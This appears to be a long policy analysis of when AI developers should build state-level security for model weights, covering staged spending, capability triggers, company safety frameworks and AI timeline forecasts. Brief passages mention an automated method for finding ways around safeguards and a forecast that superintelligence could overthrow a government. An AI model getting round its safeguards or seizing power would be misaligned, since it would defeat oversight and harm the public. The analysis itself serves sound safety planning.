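Strict security rules slow research when they take effect, whether or not a developer has prepared for them. A developer that imposes them in a hurry, with untested tools and untrained staff, will probably lose more research time than one that has practised.

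### Secrecy and concentration of power

Very strong secrecy could also hide what the developer itself is doing, a harm that would not appear in its own accounts. If employees knew only about their own compartments, few of them could tell whether the company was using its most powerful model safely or honestly. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include company review of what staff publish and rules about what they post on social media, so journalists, regulators and the public would learn less.

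A small group with sole access to a model that could automate AI research might also gain a lot of power over everyone else. Putting the facilities under government control, as Nevo proposes, would give more of that power to officials.

The usual reply is that a developer can build in access for independent evaluators. An evaluator could test a model inside the building and publish the conclusions without taking away the weights or any technical secrets. The SL5 standard lets people without the highest clearance enter under constant escort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards.

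This only works if the developer can't control the evaluation. Under the draft standard, the developer decides who gets clearance, and an evaluator's test programs would need testing and signing like any other software. A developer that disliked a test could delay it indefinitely. The developer should therefore agree before activation which evaluators may enter, how quickly it must approve their software and what they may publish. The building plans also need workspace for evaluators, since adding another entrance or connection to a finished facility would be expensive and weaken its security.

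## Committing in stages

Most of the downsides of hardening too early begin when a developer signs large contracts or makes its researchers work under strict rules. The developer can delay much of both while it starts on the parts of SL5 that take longest.

In the example used so far, security costs 100 and prevents a loss of 500 if a dangerous capability arrives, which has a probability of 0.3. Buying everything now was worth 50. Waiting a year was worth 120 if the developer could still finish in time, and 0 if it couldn't. Suppose it instead spends 20 now on the slow parts, and another 90 only if the danger appears. This plan is worth

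−20 + 0.3 × (500 − 90) = 103

The full price rises from 100 to 110 because doing a job in two parts usually costs more. But if the danger never appears, the developer spends 20 instead of 100. On average, the two-part plan saves 56 by avoiding unneeded work and adds 3 in extra costs, so it costs 53 less than doing the whole job at once.

| Case | Buying everything now | Buying in stages |
|---|---|---|
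| Original example | 50 | 103 |
| Loss of 5,000 | 1,400 | 1,453 |
| Chance of danger is 10% | −50 | 21 |
| Slow parts cost 70 and the rest 40 | 50 | 68 |
| 60% chance that the second stage finishes in time | 50 | 43 |
| The same, with a loss of 5,000 | 1,400 | 853 |
| Second stage is certain to finish too late | 50 | −20 |

Buying everything now is better than doing nothing only if the chance of danger is above 20%. Spending the first 20 is worthwhile if the chance is above about 5%, so people who disagree about how likely dangerous models are could still agree to prepare for them.

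The slow parts of SL5 probably cost much more than a fifth of the total, since they include buildings and chips. If they cost 70 of the 110, staging still helps but saves less money, and its main benefit is that researchers can keep working normally until the developer activates the security.

The case for staging depends on the first payment shortening the rest of the work. If the second stage might finish too late, staging is better than buying everything now only when the chance of finishing in time is above 65%, or above 96% if the loss is 5,000. A developer could easily spend its initial 20 on plans and committees and still face a three-year wait for chips. A first stage can be judged by how long the slowest remaining job would take if the danger appeared tomorrow.

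### Two ways to divide the work

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard starts with the protections that have long lead times and leaves most of the other controls to later versions. They wrote it as additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. They aim to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a developer activate it within six months of deciding to.

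The standard doesn't specify when to activate it. Each company designates which of its models need SL5, so two companies with equally capable models could follow the same standard and activate it years apart. Companies aren't required to prepare, either. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head both contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit their companies to ordering anything. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks automated AI R&D will probably arrive before SL5 on the current path.

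Nevo proposes doing the work in stages of increasing size, so that each stage tests the design before the government spends more on the next. The US government would begin with a feasibility study to check whether any existing government or commercial site could be converted, and to settle the construction requirements and legal authority. Small pilot facilities would follow, and then the full-scale data centres.

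In the meantime, the pilots could run sensitive jobs for government customers and house a model in an emergency if it is found to be dangerous only after training.

A pilot is most valuable if the design might not work at all, as some of RAND's experts suspect. Suppose the finished facility has a 60% chance of stopping a state. If the developer learns whether it works only after paying for everything, the staged plan is worth 43 instead of 103. If the developer can find out by spending the first 2 of its 20 on a pilot, and stops if the design fails, the plan is worth 61.

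Done strictly in order, though, a six-month study, a one-year pilot and two years of construction would take three and a half years, longer than the two to three that Nevo allows for the whole sprint. To finish sooner, the builders would have to start some slow work before the pilot ends. Committing to a site early is fairly safe because almost any design needs one, but committing to chips is riskier because the pilot might show that the design needs different ones.

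### Where to set a trigger

However a developer divides the work, it needs a rule for when to start the next stage. It can use a trigger, which is an observable result or event that commits the developer to the next round of spending.

Suppose the ability that makes a model dangerous doubles every *d* months and the next stage takes *L* months. The ability will double *L*/*d* times while the stage is under way, so the developer has to start when its models are a factor of

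2^(*L*/*d*)

below the danger level. For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a month's work, and this length doubles every six months. If the next stage takes two years, the factor is 16, and the developer must start when its models can do ten-hour tasks. If preparation has cut the next stage to six months, the factor is 2, and it can wait until they manage 80 hours.

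| Time the next stage takes | Ability doubles every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times below | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 64 times | 23 times |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | 1,024 times | 181 times |

With a six-month doubling time, a five-year programme would have to start when models could do about nine minutes of an expert's work, and few boards would order shielded buildings on that evidence. A trigger is of little use for stages this long, because the best models have probably passed it already. Even the ten-hour trigger for a two-year programme would already have been reached if the ability were hacking, since Mythos Preview completed a 12-hour task in spring 2026.

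Getting the doubling time wrong also causes less delay if the trigger is set closer to the danger level. A developer relying on the AI Security Institute's earlier estimate of eight months for hacking would have set the trigger for a two-year programme three doublings below the danger level. At the institute's later estimate of 4.7 months, three doublings take only 14 months, so the security would be ten months late. With a six-month activation, the same mistake would make it about two and a half months late.

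The developer must also allow for the time between tests, because a model may cross the trigger the day after a test. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the gap between its tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. If abilities double every six months, a six-month gap doubles the margin the trigger needs, from a factor of 2 to 4 for a stage that takes six months and from 16 to 32 for one that takes two years.

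Such a margin is difficult to measure. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold margin, measured by how far the company scaled up its models. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to show that margin and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough estimates instead.

### If-then commitments

AI companies mostly use triggers in what Painter calls if-then commitments. If a model crosses a capability threshold before the matching protection is ready, the company stops developing more capable models until that protection is in place.

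Painter likes these commitments because people can agree to them without agreeing about timelines. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away expects the commitment to impose no burden. Painter has also seen such commitments change how companies treat security. Once managers realise that unfinished security could delay the next model, they hire more people to finish it.

The agreement works less well when protection takes years to build. If a company needs two years, it must either start spending when its models are a sixteenth as capable as the dangerous ones, which the sceptic objects to, or be ready to halt for two years when its models reach the threshold. A company that has already prepared would need to halt for only six months. That is still a lot to ask, but outsiders have more reason to believe the company would do it.

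A company may also be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR, where Painter works, designed AI research tasks that take an expert eight hours. By February 2025, models did about as well on these tasks as people did in their first two hours. Painter expected even day-long tasks might soon be too easy to show what models couldn't do. He suggested that companies might have to look at how much their own researchers use the models, or at reports of incidents.

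Anthropic met this problem with biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, the third level on its own scale of safeguards (separate from RAND's), because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later it still couldn't show that the risk was high. When it announced a new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most of the quick tests, and that a long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. More powerful models are available before such trials finish.

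A developer can deal with some of this ambiguity by acting once it can no longer rule out the danger, rather than waiting for proof. In the staged example, spending the remaining 90 is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 18%, or above 1.8% if the loss is 5,000. OpenAI used a trigger of this kind in August 2026. After a few days of tests and advice from experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model.

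But a company also has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy while working there, describes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached certain capability levels would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked those capabilities or that its protections were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he was not a neutral judge of that.

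Painter worried more that companies would cross their own red lines because a rival had done so, which he thought quite likely. In that case, he would prefer that they tell governments and the public they can no longer manage the risk, rather than pretend that nothing has changed.

A company will be more tempted to dispute a test result the longer the delay it would cause. Admitting that a model has crossed the threshold would delay a prepared company by months and could delay an unprepared one by years. Even a delay of months may tempt a company in a close race, so someone outside the team building the model should decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

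### What current frameworks require

Google DeepMind comes closest to placing a trigger below the danger level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", which should signal that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the threshold.

However, this margin covers the time between assessments, not the time it takes to build security. Google DeepMind may also decide which protections to use only once a model has reached the critical level. That could work for new access rules, but it is much too late to start constructing a building. The company runs lighter checks after training but ties its full assessment to a model's first outside release. A model kept for internal use might therefore never get the full assessment.

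Once a model reaches a critical level, its weights should have the security level the framework recommends. But Google DeepMind can also accept a different level that it judges adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models at that level. If every leading developer were at SL3, SL3 could count as adequate for almost any model under that clause. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, makes a milder version of this criticism. It welcomes a new, stricter "Security Level 2+" standard but objects to the company's reliance on its own judgement.

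OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, points out that High capabilities in biology and chemistry trigger security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical ones.

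In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. That August, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. OpenAI showed it was willing to stop some work, at least for a while. But it was still revising its rules when one of its models might already have reached the highest level, and by then only protections that could be put in place quickly could help.

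| Developer | Warning before the highest level | Security required at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Alert thresholds, based on the time between assessments | The recommended level, or another that the company judges adequate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The High level | Not yet specified |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None specifically for automated AI R&D | No fixed level for itself, but roughly SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry |

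None of the three frameworks requires a company to start building by a date calculated from the lead time for SL4 or SL5.

### How Anthropic's security commitments changed

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and its record is the best documented. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection. Stricter standards, called ASL-4 and ASL-5, were to follow for more capable models.

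On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard. The standard had covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. It called the revision minor, but a recruited employee may give a spy the longest-lasting access, and after the change a company could meet ASL-3 without being able to stop such an employee.

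According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff had never agreed on what the standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even a skilled engineer with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks the company probably met that lower standard even without one of its main new measures, a limit on outgoing data. The footnote may therefore have been a more honest account of what Anthropic could do than the old wording, but it also relaxed the requirement just as it fell due.

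Karnofsky credits the ASL-3 deadline with making Anthropic build up its security staff faster and focus more on protecting weights. But he worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures and neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

A bigger change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that SL4, which the old policy called the ASL-4 security standard, moved from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, but it kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

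Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, keeps this division. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry once models can automate AI R&D. Thiergart and colleagues propose a higher level for a laboratory at that point. For itself, Anthropic promises to complete research projects on extreme security, keep central records of its AI development, and use AI to search those records for threats.

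The threshold for automated AI R&D is also a poor trigger for security measures that take a long time to put in place. A model reaches this threshold when it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. By then the developer already has the model that needs protecting. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, but has not yet set any.

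### Why Anthropic dropped the SL4 commitment

Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to make the company secure against states in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar. He also doubted that a pause would make anyone safer while competitors continued.

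In his account, the commitment wasn't producing useful work either. ASL-4 was so distant and vague that staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon. He concluded that a public goal motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner will run faster trying to set a personal record than a world record.

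Williams and Freund published their assessment through the research organisation GovAI, but the views are their own. At first they reacted rather negatively, fearing that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after a closer look. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also valued the new policy's addition of regular risk reports, which cover some internal models, and a public roadmap of safety goals.

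Other critics were harsher. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change mainly as a question of whether Anthropic broke its promises. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, one commenter reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as binding, and argued that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that the change took him about a year of work, so Anthropic could hardly revise it at will.

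Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic couldn't have reached SL4 or SL5 in time by starting in 2026, which is a reason to start the slow work well before a threshold is close. The old policy didn't do this. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never properly defined ASL-4 or explained how it would get there. A three-year preparation programme begun when the company published its first policy would have ended in September 2026. It might well have failed to reach SL5, since some of the equipment didn't exist. SL4 should have been easier, and even a partly finished programme would have made a pause shorter.

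### The isolated-network study

The new roadmap replaced distant requirements with dated goals, one of which concerns the slow parts of SL5. Anthropic wanted to find out how its researchers could work on isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the outside, and how much this would slow them down. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records each version of the goal.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic announced |
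|---|---|
| 19 February | It would choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April |
| 2 April | It had chosen the isolated-network study, and would finish a list of components and a first estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May |
| 5 May | It moved that deadline to 30 September |
| 19 October | It had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal |

Anthropic postponed the study to put more people on general security improvements, which it expected to do more good. That was a reasonable choice for a company that may still be slightly short of SL3. But it would also delay any order that depended on the study's results by four and a half months. With abilities doubling every six months, models become about 1.7 times as capable in that time.

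In the same update, Anthropic said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. If they take longer, a developer that might need them in three years has even less time to spare. Anthropic's doubt is a reason to drop the study only if the need will certainly come before the networks are ready and the developer won't delay its models.

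By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also looked at which systems would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need, and begun to introduce some of them. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon. This work should give the company better estimates than outsiders have.

The project was also meant to include matching physical security, but Anthropic says it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". Physical protection includes some of the slowest parts of SL5, so the company made most progress on the parts it could probably have done later. The October update gives no figures for costs, timelines or lost productivity, and doesn't revisit whether isolated networks are feasible. Anthropic may have omitted these details deliberately, since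 it withholds parts of the roadmap that could help attackers.

### Dates for preparation, triggers for activation

Because the isolated-network study had a target date, outsiders could see when it slipped, by how much and for what stated reason. They couldn't have seen this if the study had been tied to a capability threshold, because only the developer and a few evaluators know what its internal models can do. A dated goal also doesn't give anyone a reason to play down a model's abilities.

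Companies can also meet such goals. Anthropic planned to build an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards by January 2027, and finished it in October 2026. The method matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. But this was a software project that the company fully controlled. A chip order or a vetting scheme depends on suppliers and governments, so it is more likely to be late.

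A security goal with a fixed date can come too late if models improve faster than expected. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal, which covers a long list of improvements, is due on 1 July 2027, and the company aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the list. If the early forecast is right, the models could arrive several months before these improvements are in place. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then, but it hasn't made the models' arrival conditional on that.

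It therefore makes sense to schedule preparation by date and tie activation to a capability trigger. A trigger for a two-year programme would have to be so far below the danger level that nobody would trust it, but developers can set a date for choosing a site or settling chip requirements without agreeing on what a model can do. Activation is costly and quick, so a developer should wait for evidence, and a trigger only two to four times below the danger level is close enough to provide meaningful evidence. The same trigger can also bring forward any unfinished preparation.

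A company can still move its dates, as Anthropic did, and it judges for itself whether it has met its goals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its roadmap goals, which would be harder to reinterpret than "broadly achieved". Goals should also be narrow enough that progress on one part can't hide delay on another. If Anthropic had given the physical controls their own deadline in April, it would have had to report in October that they were late.

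## What short, medium and long timelines imply

A developer that schedules its preparation by date still has to choose the dates. In late 2026, forecasts of very powerful AI ran from early 2027 to 2040. The range is this wide partly because forecasters were predicting different events, and only some of those events help much in estimating when a developer needs SL5.

### Which event each forecast is about

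The SL5 standard is meant mainly for laboratories close to fully automating AI research, so the most useful forecasts are about AI that can take over that research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls such an AI a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the group's forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

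Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) distinguishes AI that matches the best AI researchers from AI that matches the best experts in every field. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil and the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes every human expert. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, describes a more extreme event in Patel's *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines its event the most loosely and calls it "plausible" without giving a probability.

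| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI | Plausible as soon as early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Under 50% in 2027, but something close to it is likely by the end of 2028 |
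| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
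| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's 2040 date for full automation is the least useful of these forecasts for planning security. Full automation presumably includes physical jobs, and a developer would need SL5 well before AI could do all of those. It would also need SL5 before an intelligence explosion ended, so Erdil's probability that a developer will need SL5 before 2029 should be at least 20%.

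Anthropic's definition has the opposite problem, because it includes AI that speeds up research without automating it, and some of that has already happened. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). That acceleration is close to the doubling Anthropic uses as one of its criteria for automated AI R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed what it calls the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic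 risk from them was low.

SL5 could also be needed later than automated research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls for protection against very well-resourced thieves by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with help from a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing used to train a leading model. That might happen at the same time as automated research, or later, or never. A developer that expects automated research in 2027 might therefore have longer to build SL5, but it can't know how much longer.

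Lifland and colleagues and Christiano also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments did, their dates would move back.

### How far forecasts have moved

In 2025 Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. AGI usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Patel's date is now 2030, for AI that matches the best experts. Erdil appeared with Tamay Besiroglu in a 2025 podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, and now has a median forecast of 2040. The events aren't identical, but both forecasts seem to have become earlier by a decade or more.

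The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier over time. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would have put the transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

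Individual forecasts changed even faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August, Halstead gave that milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. By November, Halstead expected AI to be able to replace the researchers as well, probably in 2027.

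A developer that waited for these forecasts to settle could have missed its chance to start in time. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI could replace all AI researchers before 2029. A developer aiming to finish a two-year project by then had until the end of 2026 to start. Three months later, his forecast was 2027, so the developer would have needed to start by the end of 2025.

The November forecasts are less independent than they look, because Lifland and colleagues, Patel and Mowshowitz were all responding to METR's report on Anthropic. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts are moving in the right direction but that some people are overreacting.

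Lifland and colleagues' methods also give different dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028. Even under their most aggressive model, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance, and they aren't sure why the model was wrong. After an error this large, they should be unsure about the next year too.

Still, the speed-up is important evidence if it is real. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a median of five years until AI matched human AI researchers. Redwood would have cut this to about two and a half years if AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as fast, which it thought very unlikely. It expected such a boost to make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, almost exactly the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer.

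Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether success on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested both in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When they asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Patel replies to this kind of objection that AI companies mostly need to know whether a new method works, which they can check by training a model with it. That is true of many experiments, but choosing which ones are worth the computing power still takes judgement.

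### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a security project takes two years and the need for it, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. The table compares starting now with starting in a year. The last column shows how much longer, on average, a developer goes without protection it needs if it waits the year.

| Median date of need | In time if started now | In time if started in a year | Loss from waiting | Extra months unprotected |
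|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 6 months | 6.3% | 1.6% | 5 points | 11.6 |
| In 2 years | 50.0% | 35.4% | 15 points | 6.9 |
| In 6 years | 79.4% | 70.7% | 9 points | 3.0 |
| In 14 years | 90.6% | 86.2% | 4 points | 1.4 |

Waiting reduces the chance of finishing in time the most when the median is about two years away. The project will usually be too late whenever it starts if the median is six months away, and will usually be in time even after a year's delay if the median is 14 years away. For longer projects, waiting has its largest effect at a later median. With a five-year project, the effect is largest when the median is just under four years away, where waiting lowers the chance of finishing in time by about seven percentage points.

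The last column leads to a different conclusion. With a median of six months, a year's delay adds almost a full year in which the lab has a dangerous model and too little protection. If a state would steal the model soon after it was trained and use it to build successors, later security would prevent little harm, and the chance of finishing in time is the better guide. If the risk continues month after month, as the *c*/(*c* + *k*) rule assumes, late security is still valuable, and a very short timeline is a strong reason to start at once.

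A developer can also improve its odds of finishing in time by postponing the model. With a median of six months, starting now and committing to a one-year postponement raises the chance from 6% to 25%. An 18-month postponement raises it to 50%.

### Why a sceptic might start now

Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of needing SL5 before 2029 and thinks being a month late is four times as bad as being a month early. Under the *c*/(*c* + *k*) rule, they should accept a 20% risk of being late, so they should aim to be ready by the end of 2028, which means a two-year project would have to start now.

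Erdil's forecast would support that decision even though its median is 2040, because the rule uses only the early part of a forecast. If the yearly chance were constant, a 20% chance before 2029 would put the median about six years away, so for this purpose Erdil's forecast belongs in the table's six-year row.

Other sceptics could reasonably wait. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites Ramez Naam's argument that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent. Someone persuaded by Naam might see only a 5% chance of needing SL5 before 2029, and should then aim for that date only if being late is at least 19 times as bad as being early. That condition is hard to meet for strict rules that slow every researcher, but easier for choosing a site or writing chip requirements, since having those ready early does little harm.

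Someone certain that the need will come in 2027 has less reason than Erdil to order a shielded building, because it would be finished too late to meet that need on time. This doesn't hold if the developer will postpone its models or if the building would still be useful when finished late.

### Three portfolios

A developer that expects to need SL5 within about a year should put most of its effort into work it can finish in months. It can reduce access to the weights, limit outgoing data and search for intruders. It can also check that answers come from the intended model, a project Anthropic chose in April 2026 and had working as a prototype by October. During that project, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one rare but harmless fault. A developer with so little time also needs to decide in advance which models it would postpone,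 because it can't have SL5 ready in time without postponing some.

If the need is two to six years away, the slow parts of SL5 deserve most of the new money. Sites, chip requirements and staff vetting can all be ready in time, and a year's delay lowers the chance of success more than it would on a shorter or longer timeline. Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. By that estimate, a company that started that month would not have most of them ready until after April 2027.

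With ten years or more, a developer should avoid buying equipment that will be outdated before anyone needs it. It could instead pay for pilot facilities, better standards and research into cheaper protection. Halving the cost of SL5 would be worth far more than building an expensive version eight years early. A long timeline also gives spies more years to recruit insiders and get into networks, so the developer can't neglect ordinary security.

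| Work | Need within about a year | Need in two to six years | Need in ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing SL3, searching for intruders | Most urgent | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term logs and dated copies of data and code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help from counterintelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for postponing a model | Yes, now | Yes | Yes, but not urgent |
| Comparing sites, writing requirements | Useful if models are postponed | Yes, now | Yes, on a small scale |
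| Construction, chip orders, large-scale vetting | Usually too late | Main new expense | Wait |
| Research into cheaper protection | Little help | Some | Main new expense |

The first four rows belong in all three portfolios. They meet the test Fist and colleagues apply to government policy, that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D proves unlikely. Fist and colleagues recommend that the FBI, NSA and CIA help developers monitor their software, compartmentalize sensitive information and mislead spies. Developers could use that help against today's thieves regardless of what happens in 2027.

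Site comparisons and written requirements also nearly belong in all three portfolios, because they cost little and could be useful even under the shortest timeline if AI progress slows. The portfolios conflict mainly over construction. Staff may also be scarcer than money, and Anthropic's decision to put quicker improvements ahead of its isolated-network study makes most sense under a short timeline.

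### The likeliest timeline, or the one where work matters most

A developer rarely believes in only one timeline. Suppose it gives a 40% chance to the table's six-month forecast, 25% to the two-year one, 20% to the six-year one and 15% to the 14-year one. Starting the two-year project now instead of in a year raises its overall chance of finishing in time by about eight points. The two-year forecast accounts for 3.7 of those points and the six-month forecast for only 1.9, even though the developer considers it the most likely.

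This is the argument for planning around the timelines where action matters most. Work does no good on a timeline where it would come too late, however likely that timeline is. A developer that planned only for the most likely timeline would drop the project, and would then be unprepared in the 60% of cases where the project had a reasonable chance of success.

The timeline that matters most depends on how long the work takes, though. If a protection takes three months, starting it three months from now instead of today lowers the result by about 11 points overall, and the six-month forecast accounts for roughly three-quarters of that loss. The developer should therefore plan its quick work mainly for the short timeline and its buildings mainly for the medium one.

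Such weighting is hard to trust because how much a project would help is often harder to judge than when AI will arrive, and the judgement is easy to bias. Executives who don't want to postpone a profitable model could decide that nothing can be done about 2027 and focus on a comfortable plan for 2030. Staff who expect the crisis next year may put little effort into a building that opens after it.

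A theft in 2027 might also do more harm than one in 2030, because governments and companies would have had less time to prepare. If it did about twice as much harm, the six-month forecast would matter as much as the two-year one even for the slow project. But a theft might add little harm if rivals were only months from building an equally capable model themselves.

Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and also any plan that fails if the decisive events come later. That is a sensible minimum, and the second condition applies even to people who are confident about 2027. Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a substantial slowdown, and Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets. If either happened, a developer that had dismissed SL5 as too late would have time to build it. If the pause had to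 last until SL5 was ready, each month cut from the remaining construction time beforehand would shorten the pause by a month.

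## The argument for state-level hardening now

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for protecting AI developers against states in June 2024, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The AI Futures Project told a similar story the next year in its scenario *AI 2027*. Zach Stein-Perlman gave a shorter and more cautious version in a post on developers' security plans for AI Lab Watch. Put together, their argument has five premises:

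1. Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy and the military balance between countries, may be near.
2. Great harm would follow if a state stole the weights of such a model.
3. Developers can reach state-level security.
4. They have to start early, because the work takes years.
5. Each developer should start even if the others don't.

If all five are true, a developer should start building SL5 now. None of the three sources defends the fifth outright. Aschenbrenner wants all American developers to accept the burden together, and Stein-Perlman thinks if only one company worked under SL5, it would become less competitive.

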